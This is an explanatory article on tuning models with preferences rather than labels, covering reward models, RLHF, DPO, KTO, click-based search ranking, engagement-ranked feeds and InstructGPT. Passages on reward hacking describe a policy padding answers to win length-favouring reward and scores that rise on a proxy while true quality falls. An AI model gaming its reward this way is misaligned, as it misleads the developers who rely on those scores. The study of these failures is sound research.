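# Tuning models on user preferences instead of annotator labels

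## Labels, comparisons and user signals

Preference tuning adjusts a machine-learning model using records of what people liked, instead of, or in addition to, answers that somebody marked as correct. For most of the history of applied machine learning, developers trained models only on the marked answers, which are called labels. A company hired annotators, gave them written instructions and trained a model to reproduce their answers. This works well when an input has one right output, such as the language of a sentence. It works less well for a language model, a program that produces text, because a request such as "explain this bill to me" has thousands of acceptable answers and nobody knows how to write a rule that scores them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook on these methods, treats preferences as the fallback for tasks without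 a right answer, such as judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

Annotators and users both supply preferences. Annotators, or raters, are paid to judge or write examples according to instructions. Users come to the product for their own purposes and follow no guidelines about what to prefer. A user signal is any evidence of a user's judgement. It can be explicit, such as a vote or a thumbs up, or implicit, such as a click, an accepted edit, or a follow-up message that begins with "no, I meant".

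### One answer, three records

A hypothetical shoe shop with a support chatbot gives refunds for 30 days and free repairs for a year. A customer writes that the boots she bought six weeks ago leak and that she wants her money back. In answer A, the bot declines the refund, offers the repair and links to the form. In answer B, it apologizes warmly and promises a refund that the shop will not pay.

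The record of this exchange depends on who judges it. The fields below follow Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a software library for training language models.

| Source of the judgement | Stored fields | The boots |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's label | prompt, completion | her question; answer A |
| Rater's comparison | prompt, chosen, rejected | her question; answer A; answer B |
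| User signal | prompt, completion, true or false | her question; answer A; false (a thumbs down) |

An annotator produces the label by reading the question and the shop's rules and writing answer A. A developer uses the record for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training that raises the probability the model assigns to the annotator's words. The record contains no bad answer, so nothing in it marks B as wrong. Each record takes as long to produce as a competent person needs to write a reply.

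Comparing two replies is easier than writing one, since most people can tell a good reply from a poor one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. Raters still follow instructions, such as "accuracy before tone". As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the label shows only that the chosen reply is better than the other, and both may be wrong. The training data often omits the strength of the preference too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its early raters use an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then reduced each judgement to a single winner for training.

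The customer sees one answer and reacts to it, or does nothing. She wanted a refund, so she presses thumbs down on the reply that an annotator would have written, which refuses it. Nobody told her to judge the quality of the answer separately from the disappointing news, and the record doesn't include another answer that she would have preferred. If the bot had shown her answer B, she would probably have pressed thumbs up, because she would not yet have known that the refund wasn't coming.

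A customer's record also exists only if she chose to press a button. Suppose the bot replies to 1,000 customers and satisfies 600 of them. If 1% of the satisfied customers press thumbs up and 5% of the others press thumbs down, the shop collects 6 likes and 20 dislikes. Its data shows a 23% approval rate, although 60% of the customers were satisfied. Real response rates can be even lower. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot drew a heart reaction. A missing reaction is hard to interpret, because the customer may have been content, indifferent or unaware of the button.

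Disagreement also means different things in labels and in preferences. *From “Labels” to Supervision Engineering* (Zhao, 2026), a set of slides for a Brandeis University course, contrasts labels, which approximate an objective target, with preferences, which express value judgements. If two annotators write down different refund periods, one of them has made a mistake, but two raters who disagree on whether an apology is too long may both be right about what they like. The choice of raters then determines which responses count as better.

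### From comparisons to a score

A comparison of two old answers is of little direct use for a question that nobody has asked yet. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

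Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.73, so raters should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

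To fit the reward model, a developer goes through the recorded comparisons and adjusts the model to make this loss small on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, a comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Each adjustment moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices more likely.

The formula rests on the strong assumption that one number per answer can represent what people want. Lambert lists reasons to doubt it: preferences change over time, depend on how the choice is framed, have many dimensions, and for complex matters can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A simpler problem arises even in the shoe shop example. If half of the raters always prefer short replies and the other half always prefer long ones, the two replies get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared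 about length.

The reward model then guides the training of the policy, which is the language model under adjustment, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. This step gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to InstructGPT after a round of supervised fine-tuning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective has two parts:

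maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first part, x is a prompt and y is an answer from the policy π. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the model at the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] over the policy's own answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. The change improves the overall score only if it raises the reward by more than that.

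*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones raters compared, so a policy that moves far from those answers can get high scores for text that no rater judged. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring replies.

Both reasons arise because the reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want. The shop wants customers with working boots. It uses raters' choices as a proxy for that, and a reward model as a proxy for the choices. A proxy can rise while the thing wanted falls. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Airbnb tuned a support model on pairs in which staff had found one suggested reply clearly better. The model's helpfulness score, which came from a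 preference model and a second language model, rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the model's cited sources and those that people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team also filtered the pairs by whether staff had adopted a reply, citation overlap rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718.

Reward hacking means raising the reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. A common form is writing longer replies. Raters cannot always check the facts in a reply and may take its length as a sign of care, as Zhao notes in the Brandeis slides. The reward model then gives extra points for length, and the policy pads its answers. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake, since a rater who prefers the fuller of two replies may well be right about that pair.

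Preference data also become less useful as the model changes. Data are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that is in training. Lambert observes that people who collect preferences use the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models, and that such data work better than comparisons of other models' output. Once the bot has stopped promising refunds it cannot pay, further comparisons against answer B improve it very little, and the old comparisons don't cover its new faults. User signals have an advantage because users react to the version the company has deployed, but these signals also become outdated with the next release.

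### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and work out which policy would maximize it. For any reward r, that policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this equation expresses the reward through the policy: r equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

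loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO needs no fresh answers from the policy during training, so it takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning. A drawback, which Zhao mentions in the slides, is that a developer who suspects a bias has no reward model to inspect and has to look for the bias in the data.

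DPO still needs pairs, and the shop's thumbs come one at a time. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after two psychologists, works with single likes and dislikes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against some reference point. In KTO the score s of an answer is log(π/π₀), the amount by which training has raised its probability, and the reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model overall. The loss has one form for each verdict:

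liked answer: w₁ · (1 − σ(β(s − z)))

disliked answer: w₂ · (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

The policy lowers the loss by moving liked answers above the reference point z and disliked ones below it. If it raises liked answers by changing its behavior across the board, z rises too and the gain disappears, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers. The weights w₁ and w₂ correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. With ten dislikes for every like, the recommended setting gives each like 10 to 15 times the weight of a dislike.

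Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how far this correction goes. They discarded 90% of the liked examples before tuning Llama-7B, an openly available model from Meta, and KTO still beat DPO. In another test, they kept only one answer for each prompt, which left 72% less data. A different model tuned this way won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 60.0% after DPO, a gap inside the margin of error. They recommend KTO for likes and dislikes, especially when the two are badly out of balance, and DPO for clean, consistent pairs. They also favour KTO for noisy, contradictory pairs, because examples with extreme scores, many of which are mistakes, hardly affect its training. For the same reason, KTO may ignore examples that are hard but correct.

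These results are limited evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The likes and dislikes came from existing comparison datasets that the researchers had split up, the language model GPT-4 picked the winners, and the researchers call for trials in deployed products. The weights also correct only for the number of likes and dislikes. In the shoe shop, they can balance 6 likes against 20 dislikes, but they cannot account for the 594 satisfied customers who pressed nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a developer may tune a model to an unrepresentative part of the population without noticing.

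### Labels remain in use

Current training still uses labels, combining imitation of written answers with preferences and answers that a program can check. Imitation usually comes first, because a model that cannot yet hold a conversation produces few replies worth comparing. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that larger Llama models could skip this step when trained with KTO. Automatic checks are used where correctness has a definite test, such as whether a mathematical result matches the known answer or code passes its tests.

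These methods overlap. A developer can build a preference pair without a rater by using a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. In Lambert's example, a request asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only, and a few lines of code check which reply obeyed. For the shoe shop, a program could check any promised refund against the date of purchase, annotators could write example replies to the most common complaints, and comparisons could determine the tone. Language models also do some of the judging. Lambert adds that the balance between human and machine preferences in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them.

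### Workflow, collection and measurement

Moving from labels to preferences raises three practical questions, for search engines as much as for coding assistants. The first is how the workflow changes, including who judges, when they do so, and how soon their judgements affect the model. The second is how the data are collected, who provides them, and who doesn't. The third is how to tell whether the new model is better without a list of correct answers to check it against.

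In an offline evaluation, developers run the model on stored prompts before any user sees it. Often an LLM judge, a language model, grades the output in place of a person. In an A/B test, developers give different versions to users at random and compare what the users do.

Airbnb staff used to annotate old customer support conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and one model update took three months. Zhao and colleagues instead had 40 support agents judge replies during their live work. The agents saw two suggested replies in random order, picked the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, and flagged any missing information. Updates then took weeks. These agents are both raters and users, because they earn a wage and work through a fixed series of questions but also need a reply they can send to a waiting customer.

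Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day, and the pilot gathered more than 5,000. Reviewers checked whether the annotations matched what the agents had then written to customers. Agreement on preferences rose from 0.635 in the old workflow to 0.832, and agreement on the relevance of the retrieved documents rose from 0.436 to 0.923. In a further trial with about 2,000 cases, annotating during the conversation instead of afterwards improved agreement only for reports of missing information, from 63.9% to 76.5%. A language model screened the records and removed about a third of them before the team trained the model that writes replies.

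Human judges preferred the tuned model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%, and agents adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. The listed measures rely on judgements by staff, hired judges or other models, and none includes customer ratings. The margin over the old kind of data is somewhat inflated because the team tested both on cases from the new workflow.

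## Search engines and news feeds: clicks and reactions as training data

Developers were training search engines on their users' behaviour by 2002. Until then, they had usually relied on assessors, who read a query and a document and labelled the document as relevant or not. Developers used these labels both to train a ranking and to test it. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes two weaknesses of this method besides its cost. Nobody can judge every document, so assessors looked only at the most promising ones and developers counted the rest as irrelevant. Assessors also had to guess what people meant by a query, and one person who types "jaguar" may want the car while another wants the animal.

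Clicks cost almost nothing to record and come from the person who knows what the query meant. A search engine called Direct Hit already used clicks, but its method was unpublished. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) fully described a method and tested it on live users.

### A click as a comparison

Treating clicked pages as relevant and unclicked ones as irrelevant doesn't work. Joachims cites figures from a university search engine whose operators had tried three ranking methods that human judges found clearly different in quality. If clicks marked relevant pages, the better methods should have drawn clicks nearer the top of the list, but the average click position was about 6 for all three. People looked through the first ten or so results and clicked on the most promising ones, however good or bad the selection was.

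Clicks do, however, imply comparisons. Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If she read from the top, she saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking on 3, so she probably found 3 more promising. By the same reasoning, she preferred 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. Her three clicks yield five comparisons, each with a chosen and a rejected page, like the pairs that raters produce for chatbots. Results 8 to 10 yield none, because she may never have looked at them.

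Joachims trained a ranker on these pairs. It gives each page a score s, a weighted sum of features such as the overlap between the query and the page's title. Training looks for weights that make this loss small, while a second term keeps the weights themselves small:

loss = max(0, 1 − (s(clicked) − s(skipped)))

A clicked page that leads by 1.5 points adds nothing to the loss, one that leads by 0.2 points adds 0.8, and one that trails by 1 point adds 2. Only the difference between the two scores matters, as with reward models fitted to raters' choices.

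For the live trial, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that combined and reordered the results of five others, including Google. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches from the end of October 2001. Within three weeks it had recorded 260 queries with at least one click, and Joachims trained the ranker on those.

### Interleaving: a test by users

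Joachims also used clicks to test whether the new ranking was better. He merged it with a rival ranking into one list, without showing which ranking each result came from. Wherever a user stopped reading, the numbers of top results they had seen from each ranking differed by at most one. A user with no preference should click equally often on results from both, so if one ranking gets more clicks over many queries, its results looked better to users. This method, called interleaving, differs from an A/B test because it lets each person choose between the two versions on the same query.

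The trained ranking drew more clicks than Google's on 29 queries and fewer on 13. The other 46 queries ended in a tie or without a click. It also beat Microsoft's search engine, by 18 queries to 4. It may have done better because its learned weights favoured CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers, which suited its users, a group of AI researchers. Clicks made it cheap to fit a ranking to one small group, which would hardly have justified the expense of labels, but the result is little evidence of how well the ranking would have served anyone else.

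Interleaving assumes that users click at least slightly more often on relevant links than on irrelevant ones, and that nothing else about a link affects their choice. Merging the rankings controls for position, because both get equally good places in the list. It doesn't control for one ranking favouring pages with misleadingly attractive titles, because those pages get more clicks in both the training data and the test. Like any comparison, interleaving shows only which ranking is better, and both may be poor.

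### What people look at before they click

The rule for extracting comparisons depends on a guess about what users have seen. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) checked this guess by tracking people's eyes. They gave 34 Cornell University students ten search tasks on Google, such as finding a bus company's route map or the location of the tallest mountain in New York, and obtained usable eye recordings for 29 of the students.

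The students mostly read from the top. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They looked at the result just below a click only about half the time, which supports the decision to draw no conclusions about pages further down. They gave the first two results almost equal attention but clicked on the first far more often.

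People may have clicked on the first result because Google usually put the better page first, or just because it was first. To separate these explanations, the researchers split another 22 students into three groups. One group saw Google's normal results page, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that any results had been altered. Separate judges, who did not know the original order, had rated how promising each result looked.

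In the swapped group, when the judges considered the first result better, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges considered the second result better, students still clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone 7 times. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, calculate that a difference this large between the two cases would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. They suspect that people trusted Google to have put the best page on top. The numbers are small, but the researchers controlled the order of the results experimentally.

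Position bias is the tendency of a result to gain or lose clicks because of its place in the list. It arises because people are less likely to see low results and more inclined to trust high ones. The reversed pages revealed another bias. Students who saw them looked further down and clicked on lower results, but the judges ranked those choices worse than the ones students made on normal pages. A click therefore depends on the other results shown as well as on the result itself.

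Comparisons extracted from clicks were much more reliable than single clicks. They matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first group of students, where guessing would give 50%. Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time. Joachims and colleagues used untrained judges to learn what quality a company could expect if it simply asked ordinary users. By that standard, free clicks were almost as good as explicit answers. Agreement was a little lower, at 78.2%, in the second group of students when judges read the pages themselves instead of the short summaries in the results list. Users choose from the summaries, which can make a page seem more relevant than it is.

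High agreement can also be misleading. Another rule the researchers tried assumes that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. It agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time on normal pages. But it would have scored 62.4% even if somebody had clicked the first result every time without reading, because it mostly confirms an order that Google had already got roughly right. On reversed pages, its agreement dropped to 70%.

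### Correcting for position

The comparison rule also has a systematic bias, because every comparison it produces favors a lower-ranked page over a higher one. A click on the top result passes over nothing, so it produces no comparison. A ranker trained only on these comparisons tends to reverse the existing order. Joachims worked around this in 2002 by adding 50 artificial comparisons for each click, in which the clicked page was preferred to a page drawn at random. These kept the new ranking close to the old ones, much as the KL penalty keeps a chatbot close to its starting model.

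In 2016, Joachims and colleagues replaced this workaround with a correction that has a proof behind it. They assume that a user clicks on a result if she looks at it and finds it relevant, and that the chance of her looking depends only on its position. Call that chance p. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the positions that a new ranking gives to all relevant pages, so that a good ranking has a low total:

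true loss = sum over all relevant pages of (new position)

Nobody knows all the relevant pages, because the log contains only those that users saw and clicked on. The correction divides each clicked page's contribution by the chance that its user looked at it:

estimated loss = sum over all clicked pages of (new position ÷ p)

A relevant page enters the second sum with probability p, and when it does, its new position is divided by p. On average it contributes p × (new position ÷ p), which is its new position. The estimate therefore equals the true loss on average, even though most relevant pages are missing from the log. Statisticians call p the propensity and the method inverse-propensity weighting. They had long used it to correct surveys and medical comparisons in which some people were more likely than others to enter the data.

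Suppose 1,000 customers search the help pages of the shoe shop from the previous section for "leaking boots". A page on boot care comes first, everybody looks at it, and 300 find it relevant. The page on free repairs comes fifth and would help 600 customers, but only 20% look that far.

| | Boot care (first) | Free repairs (fifth) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers it would help | 300 | 600 |
| Chance of a look, p | 1.0 | 0.2 |
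| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Clicks ÷ p | 300 | 600 |

With unweighted clicks, placing boot care first and repairs second gives a loss of 300 × 1 + 120 × 2 = 540. The opposite order gives 720, so the shop would keep boot care on top. After weighting, the losses for these two orders are 1,500 and 1,200 respectively, so the repair page moves up.

The shop still needs to know p, which it can find by moving pages around. Suppose it swaps the first and fifth results for a few customers, and they click the boot-care page one-fifth as often as usual. Fifth place then gets one-fifth of the attention that first place gets. The shop needs only these ratios, because multiplying every p by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The researchers did this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They estimated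 that the position least likely to be looked at had about 12% of first place's chance.

They then trained one ranker on three weeks of weighted clicks and another on the same clicks without weights. In interleaving tests, the weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-built ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, and it beat the unweighted ranker by 95 to 60. In a simulation based on human relevance ratings, the unweighted ranker hardly improved as clicks accumulated, because each new click repeated the same bias, while the weighted one came close to a ranker trained on the full set of ratings.

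### When the correction fails

The method can still work when users click by mistake. If users are equally likely to click by mistake on any irrelevant page they look at, the errors add the same amount to every ranking's loss, so the best ranking stays the same. In the simulation, weighting still helped when about 60% of clicks were on irrelevant pages.

Wrong values of p can do more damage. If the shop set p at 0.05, assuming that only 5% of customers look at fifth place, it would count the repair page's 120 clicks as 2,400. Setting p too high is safer. At 0.5, the page's clicks would count as 240, which is too few to move it up but closer to the truth than the raw count of 120. Small datasets cause a similar problem, because a single click on a page that 1% of users see counts as a hundred. In the simulation, the unweighted ranker did better when clicks were scarce. A common remedy is to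 set a minimum value for p, which adds some bias but makes the results steadier.

Weighting clicks cannot correct for a page that nobody sees. A document ranked ten-thousandth receives no clicks even if it is the best answer, and zero divided by any p is still zero. A company has to show such pages to some users before it can learn anything about them from clicks.

Trust is harder to handle because the simple model assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. The students at Cornell looked at the first two results about equally and still favoured the first. The swap experiment measures clicks, so its estimates include some of this effect, but they can't separate it from attention. If trust makes people click on bad pages ranked first, mistaken clicks are also no longer equally likely at every position. Joachims and colleagues note that a developer can let the chance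 of a click depend on position as well, which requires a more detailed model of user behaviour.

Even a perfect correction recovers only what people would have clicked on if they had seen everything. In search, this is often close to what they wanted, because they came with a question. In a news feed, the main problem is that it's unclear what a click means. The same doubt applies to heart reactions to a chatbot's answers and to accepted code suggestions.

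### Feeds: reactions and stated wishes

A news feed has no query, so an assessor would have nothing to judge a post's relevance against. Social media companies instead predict what each user will do with a post and rank posts by a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(repost) + …

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Users supply the reactions, but the company decides how much each one counts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Counting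 only these two reactions, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A political insult with a 2% chance of each scores 0.56 and ranks above the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between the two on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. As a baseline, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any algorithm.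 Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

In their 2023 preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the baseline tweets vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the baseline (by 0.47 standard deviations), more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) and more partisanship (0.24). Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17). These are moderate differences for ten tweets, but a regular user sees such a selection every day.

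Participants in the audit did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. In Twitter's own randomized experiments, however, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. An A/B test that measured time would therefore have favored the ranked feed, despite participants' views of its political tweets. The audit doesn't show that users disliked the ranked feed as a whole. Tweets in that feed also made readers report more happiness, along with more anger, sadness and anxiety.

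Replies may explain part of the gap. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and asked them about their personal values, such as tradition, caring for others or independence. A language model identified the values expressed in each post. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with a correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm moved up tended to go slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

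Epstein and colleagues found that people liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats leaned towards replying to posts that clashed with their values. The likely mechanism, which still needs a causal test, is that many people reply to object, and a ranking formula that treats replies as interest then shows them more posts they object to. The evidence on individual behaviour comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and few of those were replies.

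Companies can also ask users what they want. Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed from the tweets each participant rated most highly, and it contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. It may also have contained more posts that readers already agreed with, so following stated wishes could narrow what people see. In surveys, people may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, or ask for things they then ignore.

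At a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict users' survey responses and use the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can bring more users back. Engagement still carries the most weight in the rankings, partly because users react to posts far more often than they answer surveys, which makes their reactions much easier to predict.

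## InstructGPT: paid raters compare answers to users' prompts

Search engines and feeds are trained on what users do. For InstructGPT, a family of models it described in 2022, OpenAI took only the prompts from users, and it paid raters to judge the answers. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of web text and often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments.

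Researchers had already trained models on raters' comparisons for narrower tasks, such as summarizing. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to prompts of all kinds from OpenAI's customers. Their models are long obsolete, but the sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning became a template for training chatbots.

### From a customer's prompt to a tuned model

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out OpenAI's models. OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The team left out data from products that customers had built on the models, removed near-duplicates and personal details, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. It also split the data by user, so that no one's prompts were in both the training and test sets.

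The first version needed another source of prompts because customers rarely gave instructions to the existing model, which couldn't follow them. Raters wrote prompts themselves, basing some on the uses people had described when they applied for access.

| Stage | Training prompts from raters | Training prompts from customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
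| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first stage, raters wrote example answers and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, raters ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, far more than reading only two answers would. However, the pairs overlap, since each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, memorizing its examples instead of learning general patterns. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this and saved computing time.

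The third and final stage was reinforcement learning on new customer prompts, with the usual penalty for drift. It made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss, but strengthening the drift penalty did not. This stage took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

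### Raters who agreed three times in four

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the team had them flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts, and it favoured people whose flags and rankings matched its own. These raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who were not screened and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

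This level of agreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose that in every pair, 84% of raters would pick the more popular answer. Two raters then agree if both pick it (0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71) or both pick the other one (0.16 × 0.16 = 0.03), or about 73% of the time. A program that always guessed the popular answer would match an individual rater 84% of the time. If some pairs are harder than others but overall agreement is the same, the limit is lower. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of choices by raters whose judgements were in their training data, and 69.6% of choices by other raters.

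Some of the disagreement presumably came from differences in taste rather than mistakes. OpenAI could not tell how much, because to save money it had only one rater judge most comparisons, and a single rating doesn't show whether an unusual choice was careless or sincere.

### New guidelines, new tests and data with a short life

OpenAI's guidelines had to tell raters which good qualities to prioritize when they conflicted, whereas guidelines for labels define classes, such as what counts as a refund request. For the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. But for the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the team cared most about those. The team settled unclear cases with raters in a shared chat room. It also dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters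 had to guess how somebody would use the answer.

Small choices in the rating guidelines can affect the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, then listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to raters to reward humility about what one knows.

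Teams that use labels evaluate a model by counting how many stored answers it reproduces. OpenAI instead mainly used win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's answer to another's. The two kinds of measure could give opposite results. During supervised fine-tuning, the model's fit to unseen demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but raters liked the model better after further passes. The team trained for 16 passes and used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

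Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction that helped it follow instructions. Raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences. In tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

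Another test more directly compared training on comparisons with training on labels. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, many with definite answers. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Comparisons explain only part of this result, since the model trained on demonstrations alone also beat both models at least about 70% of the time. Its training prompts were closer to what customers wanted. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, while classification and question answering, which are easy to score and common in public datasets, made up about 18%.

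Comparisons also lose value as the model changes. Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller vendor contract, which might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer discards more of the early batches while both sides refine the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The training software has to be ready before the first delivery, because data that a team cannot use promptly often goes to waste.

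### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflects the preferences of several specific groups, not "human values" in general. The paid raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions. Customers chose the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. A customer might, for instance, want people to spend as long as possible on its site. These customers were also not typical of everyone affected by language models, since most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts.

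The researchers don't claim that any of these groups was the right one to ask. They doubt that one model can satisfy everyone, and suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values. Raters also saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what the customer meant, much as search assessors did.

### Optimizing the score too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured overoptimization, which earlier sections described as a risk. Doing this with human raters would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of those comparisons. Finally, they tuned a policy to score highly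 on a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

As tuning went on, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. The simplest way to produce this curve is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then follows this formula:

gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

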